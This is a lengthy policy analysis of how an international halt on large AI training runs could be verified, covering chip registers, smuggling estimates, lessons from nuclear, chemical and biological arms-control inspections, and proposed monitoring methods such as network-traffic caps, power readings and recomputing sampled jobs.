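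The large data centres that public researchers have located still hold only a minority of the world's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Coverage of China is especially thin, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

New chips are easier to track. Inspectors at the packaging plant could enter each chip's serial number, first owner and destination in a register, and both parties to any later transfer could be required to confirm it. While sales keep growing, the register would soon cover most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so a register begun that January would have covered two thirds of the world's computing power by December. If a halt also cut production, the older, unregistered chips would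 remain a large share of the stock for as long as they worked.

The register would also need a secure way to delete entries, because chips fail and owners replace them. If owners scrapped just 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, 200,000 would come off the register. A smuggler's easiest method would be to report working chips as scrap. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium in waste. For chips, a simple remedy is to have an inspector watch them being shredded.

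### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to detect when a chip has been moved, which can't be determined from its serial number. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km. Someone hiding a chip's location can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre.

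This method works well for telling whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen, but it is too coarse to tell one building from another. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, the method shows only that the chip has stopped responding. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place. Critics also worry about security, as in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

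American lawmakers' proposals have differed on whether to require the technology. A US Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of enactment. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted several alternatives, including on-site audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a lighter version by 42 votes to 0. It required neither tracking technology nor a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

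*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. The technology therefore exists, though it depends on customers leaving the software running. The proposed rule covers only exports, so it would not apply to the 72% of AI computing power that, by Epoch AI's reading of customs records, has ended up in the United States since 2022. A halt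 would need the same checks on American owners.

### Smuggled chips

The trade in banned chips is the best available evidence of how many chips can go missing. Since October 2022, the United States has forbidden the export of its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of China's computing power.

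The researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips alleged in indictments and newspaper investigations to be missing or diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles, and got about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but they aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both.

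The estimate's weak point is the assumed share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers assume about a quarter, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Earlier estimates are lower, though the ranges overlap. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025 (range 194,000 to 1.3 million), and two researchers then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone (range 20,000 to 800,000).

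One of the largest alleged cases of chips being diverted to China can be checked like a material balance, by comparing recorded imports with a physical count. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 are unaccounted for, although no court has found that they went to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

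Trade statistics support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nuclear inspectors routinely compare senders' and receivers' figures in this way, but here the comparison came long after the chips had moved. Enforcement was also slow. In the biggest indictment, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro helped send $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025, and they brought the case ten months later. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month.

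A halt would not necessarily leak as badly. The United States imposed these controls alone, with no register and no location checks, and selling the chips inside China is legal. If China had signed the agreement, it could close the market itself. But it would first have to find several hundred thousand chips whose owners have good reason to hide them, and the United States would have to trust its count.

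### If 0.1% is missing

Suppose a coalition loses track of only 0.1% of the stock. Based on the 2025 figure, that would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 62 clusters of 320 chips, each able to complete a forbidden training run in 90 days. If the stock has doubled since, the missing chips would be enough for about 125 clusters. In one place, 20,000 H100s could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. In 90 days, they could reach about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 20 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. To be sure that fewer than 320 chips were missing from the 2025 stock, the coalition would need a register accurate to 16 chips in a million.

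The IAEA has more than 220,000 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, so the same calculation gives a large figure here too, with 0.1% equal to more than 220 bombs' worth. But most of that material is plutonium inside spent fuel, which inspectors count in whole assemblies that are too radioactive to carry off. Actual thefts appear to have been tiny. The largest known seizures of highly enriched uranium weighed less than 3 kg, well short of a significant quantity. The black market in chips is much larger. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged around 400 chips per listing for cards and 1,200 for servers. The data is patchy, but if it is even roughly right, one average listing offered enough chips for a forbidden run.

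Chips are still easier to count in principle. They are discrete and carry serial numbers, so counting them involves no 1% measurement error, and a loss shows up as a missing item, as with reactor fuel. They can't be dissolved, diluted or grown, and half a dozen companies make nearly all of them. Errors in a chip register would come from bad records and dishonest owners. Governments can reduce both with money and effort, but inspections can't remove the measurement uncertainty in a tank of plutonium solution.

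In practice, today's chips are harder to account for than today's plutonium. Companies have already sold millions of them to private owners who never agreed to inspection. Chips emit no radiation, so the detectors that ports use to find nuclear material can't find them, and 320 H100s fit into 40 servers, or about one shipping container. Newer chips need less room, since one of Google's latest counts as 2.3 H100s and about 140 would match that cluster. Diverted chips can also be used immediately. A check every three months might catch a 320-chip cluster before it finished its run, but a cluster of 10,000 could finish the same run in three days.

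The five big cloud owners are probably easier to monitor, because they have auditors, shareholders and huge buildings. The nearly 5 million H100-equivalents outside those companies and China are harder to track, and a loss of just 0.4% there would account for the whole 20,000. The draft adds to the difficulty by letting anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Twenty clusters of that size, each legal on its own, would contain enough chips for a forbidden run if somebody bought and connected them. The coalition would therefore have to register small owners too and keep checking that they still had their chips, which Brazil's licensing authority failed to do with a single clinic.

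## Inspecting declared sites

A coalition can use a register to locate chips, but to enforce a halt it must also know what they are computing. Inspectors have long done comparable work at reactors, chemical plants and missile bases, and host governments have always limited what they could see.

### Nuclear and chemical plants

The IAEA makes around 3,000 inspections and related visits a year. It normally gives a day's notice of a routine inspection at sites that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though it can make some visits unannounced. The agency and the state agree in advance where in each plant inspectors may take measurements, check seals and service cameras. A state can reject individual inspectors.

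Inspections of enrichment plants had to be more limited, because anyone who learned how the centrifuges work could build their own and make bomb material. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed on a compromise with the IAEA. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls within about two hours of asking, but only a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. They can check whether anyone has rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium without seeing the machines up close. AI data centres pose much the same problem, since an inspector has to learn what kind of work is running without learning how to copy it.

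Chemical weapons inspectors had the most access at the plants where states destroyed their declared weapons, though states had the least to hide there. OPCW teams stayed at these plants around the clock and watched the chemical agent go in. Inspections of industry are much lighter. The OPCW visits roughly 240 of about 5,000 declared industrial sites a year, so the average site would be inspected about once in 20 years. Plants that handle the more dangerous commercial chemicals get more attention, with 48 hours' notice and visits of up to four days. At most others, inspectors give five days' notice and stay one day.

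The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections when there are serious suspicions. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state can still protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, switching off screens or limiting inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random.

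No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Governments have made many accusations since then, but they have preferred other channels. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, for example, Britain invited OPCW experts to analyse the nerve agent on British soil. A challenge is a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, it embarrasses the accuser and helps to clear the accused. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

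Members of an AI halt would probably be just as reluctant, and they would have less time. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors land to let them into the disputed site. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 72 hours.

### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other much deeper access. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) required them to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors from each side checked the other's initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could at first make 20 short-notice visits a year. For 13 years, American inspectors also lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

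The Votkinsk team had to look for a banned missile, the SS-20, that shared its first stage with a permitted one, the SS-25. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures, without opening a warhead. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so different patterns of neutrons came through the canister.

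The START treaties on long-range weapons used an even simpler filter. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts then removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

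Counting warheads was enough because the treaty limited their number. An AI inspector who had counted the chips would still have most of the work to do, because a halt permits some computations and forbids others on the same machines, and the inspector would have to check which ones were being run.

### Why nobody inspects biological laboratories

At a 1991 review of the Biological Weapons Convention, its members asked government experts whether verification was feasible. The experts assessed 21 possible measures and concluded in 1993 that no single one would be enough, though some combinations could be useful. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, accept visits there, and submit to investigations of suspected violations.

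The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its delegation said that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats, would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets, and would undermine export controls. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and members have never resumed the talks.

The technology made the American objections hard to answer. Daley, in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biotechnology with missiles in silos. A silo is large, fixed and obviously military. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of valuable commercial processes. Daley also blames political disputes among the negotiators over confidentiality, biodefence and exports.

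As of September 2026, the Biological Weapons Convention still had no inspectors. In December 2022, its members set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen it, with verification among the topics. The group is due to report by the next review conference, in 2027 at the latest. In December 2024, the group failed to reach consensus even on creating two advisory bodies, one on science and the other on international cooperation, neither of which would have carried out inspections. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

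A large data centre is hard to hide, like a missile silo, but its purpose can be as ambiguous as a fermenter's. The same chips could be used for lawful research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or a forbidden training run.

### How much uncertainty to accept

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The Soviets saw inspections as a cover for spying.

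Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. If there had been 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, three inspections would have covered 6% of them and seven would have covered 14%, so both offers relied on deterrence. Other disagreements remained, so a compromise on the number might not have saved the deal. The treaty signed that August left out underground tests, and the two countries carried out more than a thousand of them over the following decades.

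The United States and the Soviet Union did better in 1988, when they tested verification methods together before settling the rules. The United States had still not ratified the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, partly because American experts disagreed about how to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from tremors recorded far away. In the Joint Verification Experiments, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

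The Americans preferred to measure the explosion with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the size of the explosion can be calculated from the wave's speed. Instruments that close might also pick up signals that reveal the bomb's design, so the rules agreed in 1990 provided for equipment to block those signals. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

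The experiments worked partly because relations were already improving. Panda and McKeon conclude from the nuclear record that the main obstacles to strong verification have been political, but they still advise specialists to prepare the technical work before a political opportunity arises. In AI, however, Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China has essentially no community working on verification for treaties.

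### What an AI inspectorate would check

Researchers call the task chip-use verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes it in the most detail. In the paper's scheme, owners declare their large clusters and what they use them for. As part of the declaration, they submit the model's weights, training data and code, along with records of how busy the chips were, through technology meant to keep the contents secret.

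Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it was allowed, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no hidden chips exist. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat will exploit the weakest check, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Finding hidden chips requires different methods, which are mostly part of the search for undeclared programmes.

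**Network traffic.** Large-scale training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does. In training, many copies of a model work on different data and keep sending each other corrections to the weights. In inference, each copy can answer its own users without exchanging data with the others. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of corrections is about 1.34 terabytes, so a group of chips that sends and receives one set every 10 seconds needs about 270 gigabytes per second. For inference, a group of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at two bytes per token, needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, almost 200,000 times less.

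Inspectors could therefore cap the traffic between groups of chips at a level that inference rarely reaches but large-scale training must exceed. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on four GPUs in two machines, training used 2 to 3 gigabytes per second and text inference used about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to their cap of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at around 700 kilobytes. They also tried a training method designed to communicate less, which cut total traffic a hundredfold but still set off the alarm.

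This is encouraging, but the test used four GPUs running small models, a far smaller scale than a frontier data centre. The monitoring software also ran on the owner's machines, and the researchers say a determined owner could easily falsify its reports. They left reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for future work. Developers now rely on it heavily, and its traffic may not stand out as clearly because it consists largely of inference. The cap also does not restrict training that fits inside one group of chips, which matters for a halt with limits as low as the draft's.

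**Power.** Each training step ends with an update to the weights, which shows up in the chip's electricity use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. They recorded another 680 traces in which the operator tried to disguise training as inference.

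Even without disguise, 97% accuracy is too low for a large site, because one reading from each of 100,000 chips would produce about 3,000 wrong labels. Repeated readings would remove random mistakes, but they wouldn't help against a disguise that works every time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers detecting training at the level of the whole facility. In its model, a training run adds a regular pulse to the power draw roughly once a second, though how much of it reaches the meter depends on the building's electrical equipment.

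Inspectors can make the test harder to fool by checking whether a chip is running the job its owner declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) does this using the chip's current. Someone hiding a training run then has to imitate the declared job, not just avoid the usual signs of training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a similar approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which an inspector briefly reads the code while recording the power draw of approved work. The inspector then only needs to watch for departures from that recording and return when the owner changes the software.

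**Recomputing a sample.** A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors can take one copy, along with the data and code, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next copy. They need to repeat only a few stretches, so they need far fewer chips than the developer. The same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match unless the developer takes special care to prevent these differences. Inspectors can check inference similarly, by rerunning a question through the declared model and comparing the answers.

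Inspectors can check a small random sample of a site's recorded jobs and still have a high chance of including a violation. If a share *f* of the recorded jobs breaks the rules, a random sample of *n* jobs contains at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1% of the jobs are violations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. When 0.1% are, the same chance requires about 3,000. Either number is a small burden at a large site, which may run millions of jobs a day, but sampling cannot reveal work that was never recorded.

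**Accounting for chip time.** To find unrecorded work, inspectors would add up the operations a site's owner can prove the chips performed and compare the total with what they could have performed. Like a nuclear material balance, this method is weak at large sites, where a small percentage error can hide a forbidden amount. By the estimate used earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An unexplained 1% would be 3 × 10²⁴, three times the draft's limit for a training run. To rule out a forbidden run by accounting alone, inspectors would have to explain all but about 0.3% of the operations. Even honest owners may be unable to account for that much, since chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵.

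### Protecting the owner's secrets

Recomputing a job requires the model's weights and code, which are the most valuable things a developer has. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a system in which the data never leaves the owner's site. A tap, which is a device on the network cable, copies the traffic and computes a hash from it, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. The inspecting country receives only the hashes.

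Later, it picks some hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed facility on the site, and fails the test if the data is missing or doesn't fit the hash. Each country's computers independently repeat the work and check it against the rules. If they agree, the verdict goes out, and the owner gets a copy of every outgoing signal to check that it contains nothing else.

Each country has to trust only its own computers, which is an important advantage. Cankaya recounts that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rivals would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The equipment would ideally cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. The design still requires guards, cameras and random inspections, and Cankaya presents it as a working draft for others to criticise.

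A tap on the building's outside connections also leaves room for secret work inside. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, developed the tap for data centres that serve AI models to outside customers. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent such work, but say it makes the results hard to get out. A forbidden model could exist in the building, though its owner would struggle to move it or use it elsewhere.

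### Which methods are ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart graded many of these methods on technical feasibility and how long they would take to prepare. The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Feasibility | Time to get ready | What the owner gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the chips and confirm that they have no power | High | Under 1 year | Almost nothing |
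| Count chips on site | High | Under 1 year | Size and layout of the site |
| Monitor the gates and perimeter | High | Under 2 years | Deliveries and movements |
| Cap traffic between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Volume of traffic |
| Compare power and other readings with approved work | High | Under 2 years | Code, for a short time |
| Account for all chip time | Medium | Under 1 year | Records of all work |
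| Build chips that can only do inference | Medium | 1–4 years | Little |
| Recompute a sample of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Weights, code and data, inside a sealed facility |
| Put secure monitoring processors beside the chips | Medium | 2–5 years | Potentially everything, if the security fails |

Two of those years have passed, and most of the progress has been in small prototypes. Amodo, an engineering company, has built trial versions of network taps and traffic caps. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, its engineers are still working through basic choices, such as which parts of each message to hash. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists manufacturing at scale as an open question and calls for pilots, starting with data centres that only do inference. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a related technique in practice, running confidential safety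 evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. These used chip features that let one party test another's model without seeing it.

Those built-in features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions could withstand a hostile state. They cite 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security technologies. Designers often can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing just 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Baker and colleagues find plausible answers to every problem they identify, but expect that owners will be able to get around the technical checks until substantial further research is done. Their paper is about sites that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas 320 chips could break the draft's limit. So even if this research succeeds,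 it might not be enough for a halt as strict as the draft's.

Governments that couldn't wait for monitoring technology to mature could send inspectors instead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff and examine hardware, and would have read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. The companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Scher and Thiergart agree that access can often substitute for mature technology, because inspectors who can read the code don't have to infer what the computers are doing from their electricity use.

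AMC Insights (2026) recommends creating a new organisation to employ the inspectors, modelled on the OPCW, because of its experience with private industry, and on the test-ban organisation, because of its network of remote sensors. It warns against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on staff tenure, which drains expertise. The new organisation would also have to keep rewriting its procedures, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the OPCW can still use most of its procedures from 1997.

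### When better monitoring weakens an agreement

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder, using the example of a deal in which the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs. To check whether a run stayed under a limit, an inspector may ask about chip inventories, network traffic and how busy the machines were. The same information shows how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

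As AI tools get better at helping inspectors spot violations, they also get better at helping them infer a laboratory's schedule from apparently harmless records. A government therefore has to worry about what future tools will find in the data it shares now. If it shares less, more doubt remains about its compliance, and opponents of the deal in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access, which raises the same worry again. Daley would require monitoring that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Daley considers it still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

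The weapons treaties show that inspectors can check simple facts without learning secrets. For example, a cover over a warhead hides its design but still lets an inspector count it. The closest equivalent for AI is a cap on data traffic, but this allows only a rough check. To find out what a model was trained on, or whether somebody is using it for forbidden research, an inspector has to get much closer to the secrets.

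A halt changes Daley's calculation in two ways. Training methods lose some of their commercial value if nobody may use them for larger models, so owners have less to protect. But a halt is also meant to stop those methods from spreading, and foreign inspectors who learned them would take that knowledge home.

Some researchers expect better hardware to solve the problem. Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models under very tight security, with one-way data links and fixed software. RAND says builders could start now with proven technology. Such a site could suit a halt that lets existing models run, because fixed software would leave inspectors with less to check. But RAND recommends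 the design for national security, emergencies and pilots, since its restrictions make it awkward for general use. It also would not address the millions of chips in ordinary data centres.

AI Frontiers argues for accepting the loss of secrecy, because the main AI companies already leak through staff turnover, publications and espionage, so inspectors would reveal little that a determined rival couldn't get anyway. This is fairly convincing for commercial methods, but much less so for military and intelligence work, which often runs on the same commercial clouds. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read records of that work.

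Some advocates of a halt would avoid most of these checks by shutting down AI chips and dismantling the factories that make them. They argue that stopping AI is easier to verify than regulating it, because any running AI chip would be a violation. If some uses stayed legal, inspectors would have to distinguish them from illegal ones, and rival governments would have to keep agreeing on which uses to allow. A country that kept its chips under supervision could also renounce the agreement and start training at once. If it had given up its chips and factories, it would need years to rebuild them, which would leave time to negotiate.

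A shutdown would probably be easy to verify, since Scher and Thiergart grade it among the easiest things to confirm. But it would not reveal hidden chips, which would become more valuable once everyone else had given theirs up. It would also end services that hundreds of millions of people use, so governments would find it much harder to accept. The draft halt keeps those services, so it needs chip-use verification.

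## Finding undeclared programmes

Inspectors can check what chips are computing only at sites they know about. A government that wanted to cheat on a halt would train its model somewhere else, so the other members would need a way to find undeclared sites. Four hidden weapons programmes give an idea of how hard that is.

| Programme | Hidden | Size | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | 1982–1991 | More than 20 sites | Defeat in war, then a defector and inspectors |
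| Soviet Union, biological (Biopreparat) | 1974–1989 | About 30,000 staff | A defector |
| Syria, chemical weapons missing from its 2013 declaration | 2013 onwards | Unknown | Laboratory samples and further attacks |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, chemical | 1993–1995 | One main plant | Bad smells, soil samples and its own attacks |

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had been a member of the NPT for more than a decade when it began to enrich uranium in secret. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place each time. They had no practical way to enter other buildings in the same complex, where some of the secret work took place.

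Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, had a power supply of more than 100 megawatts. American analysts didn't recognise it as a nuclear site, partly because Iraq used an electromagnetic method that the United States had dropped after World War II. Iraq's purchases gave some warning. In March 1990, for example, British customs officers stopped a shipment to Iraq of electrical parts suited to nuclear detonators. But when the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included only two nuclear sites.

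Inspectors found the rest of Iraq's nuclear programme because Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to let them in. A defector described the enrichment equipment. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks driving away with the equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, approved in 1997 and now in force in more than 140 states. A state under the protocol declares its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material and plants. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic uranium particles and measure how enriched the particles are.

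Sampling can expose a false declaration years later. In 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The Additional Protocol's main weakness is that states join it voluntarily. Iran applied it for a time without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

### Biological and chemical programmes

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat about two years after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat was officially a civilian enterprise that made drugs and vaccines, and some of its institutes did make them. Satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show what was growing inside. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a separate military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists believed them.

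Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Even with his account, outsiders struggled to prove that it existed. British and American experts toured four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for producing vaccines, but their hosts denied that there was a weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

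Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW teams then took samples at Syrian facilities and found traces of undeclared chemicals. This showed that the declaration was false, but not where the remaining weapons were. In 2017, sarin killed dozens more people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. By late 2024, the OPCW teams had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further locations might have been involved in the programme.

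Aum Shinrikyo, a group with about 10,000 followers in Japan, built a sarin plant near Mount Fuji and bought chemicals through front companies. Neighbours complained of a foul smell in July 1994, shortly after the group used sarin to kill seven people in Matsumoto. By November, the police had found traces of sarin production in soil near the plant. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the group attacked the Tokyo subway two days earlier, killing more than a dozen people. Aum had also sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. The strain was harmless, and nobody identified it until years later.

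Satellites and purchasing records have been most useful against nuclear programmes, which need large buildings and equipment that few companies sell. In October 2003, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme two months later. Samples can reveal nuclear and chemical weapons production because it leaves lasting traces, but someone has to get close enough to collect them. Biological programmes look so much like ordinary medical work that the decisive evidence came from an insider.

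AI development resembles a nuclear programme in needing scarce equipment and large amounts of power. Unlike nuclear material, however, computation leaves no residue in a building for inspectors to sample once somebody has switched off the cluster or moved the chips. Outsiders therefore mostly have to find a hidden project while it is still running.

### The test-ban network

Arms control has one impressive system for detecting violations from a distance, the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force, but its organisation has built about 90% of the 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories planned. The plan includes 170 stations that measure vibrations in the ground, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that record sound in the oceans, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles,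 some of which also measure radioactive gases.

The network is designed to detect only nuclear explosions. Analysts can work out where an explosion happened from the times at which its seismic waves reach different stations. They can usually tell it from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault. Radioactive xenon in the air can then confirm that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, and a station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks later.

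Nuclear tests are easy to monitor because they release their energy in an instant, the waves cross borders, and very little else produces the same combination of signals. Every eight hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips releases about as much energy as a one-kiloton bomb, but it does so as steady heat, much like other heavy industry. No sensor in another country could tell from that heat that someone was training a model. The test-monitoring network also detects only tests, so it would have missed Iraq's programme, which never reached the testing stage.

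### What is visible at a data centre

Large data centres are still hard to hide from satellites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that Colossus, a site built by Elon Musk's company xAI, needs about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. Colossus had about 200,000 chips at the time, so it needed roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts.

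A power supply of that size normally arrives through transmission lines, and If Anyone Builds It points out that these are almost always above ground. The buildings are large, and the cooling equipment gives off heat continuously. Even if the builders put the chips inside a mountain, the power supply and the construction work would be hard to hide.

Public researchers already find data centres this way. Epoch AI's staff mostly use satellite images, permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the researchers can estimate a site's power use from the cooling equipment on its roof. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the actual cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. A site that appears to have 100 megawatts of cooling might therefore have between 50 and 200,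 enough for about 33,000 to 133,000 chips. Such an estimate is good enough to show that a site matters, but far too rough to count its chips.

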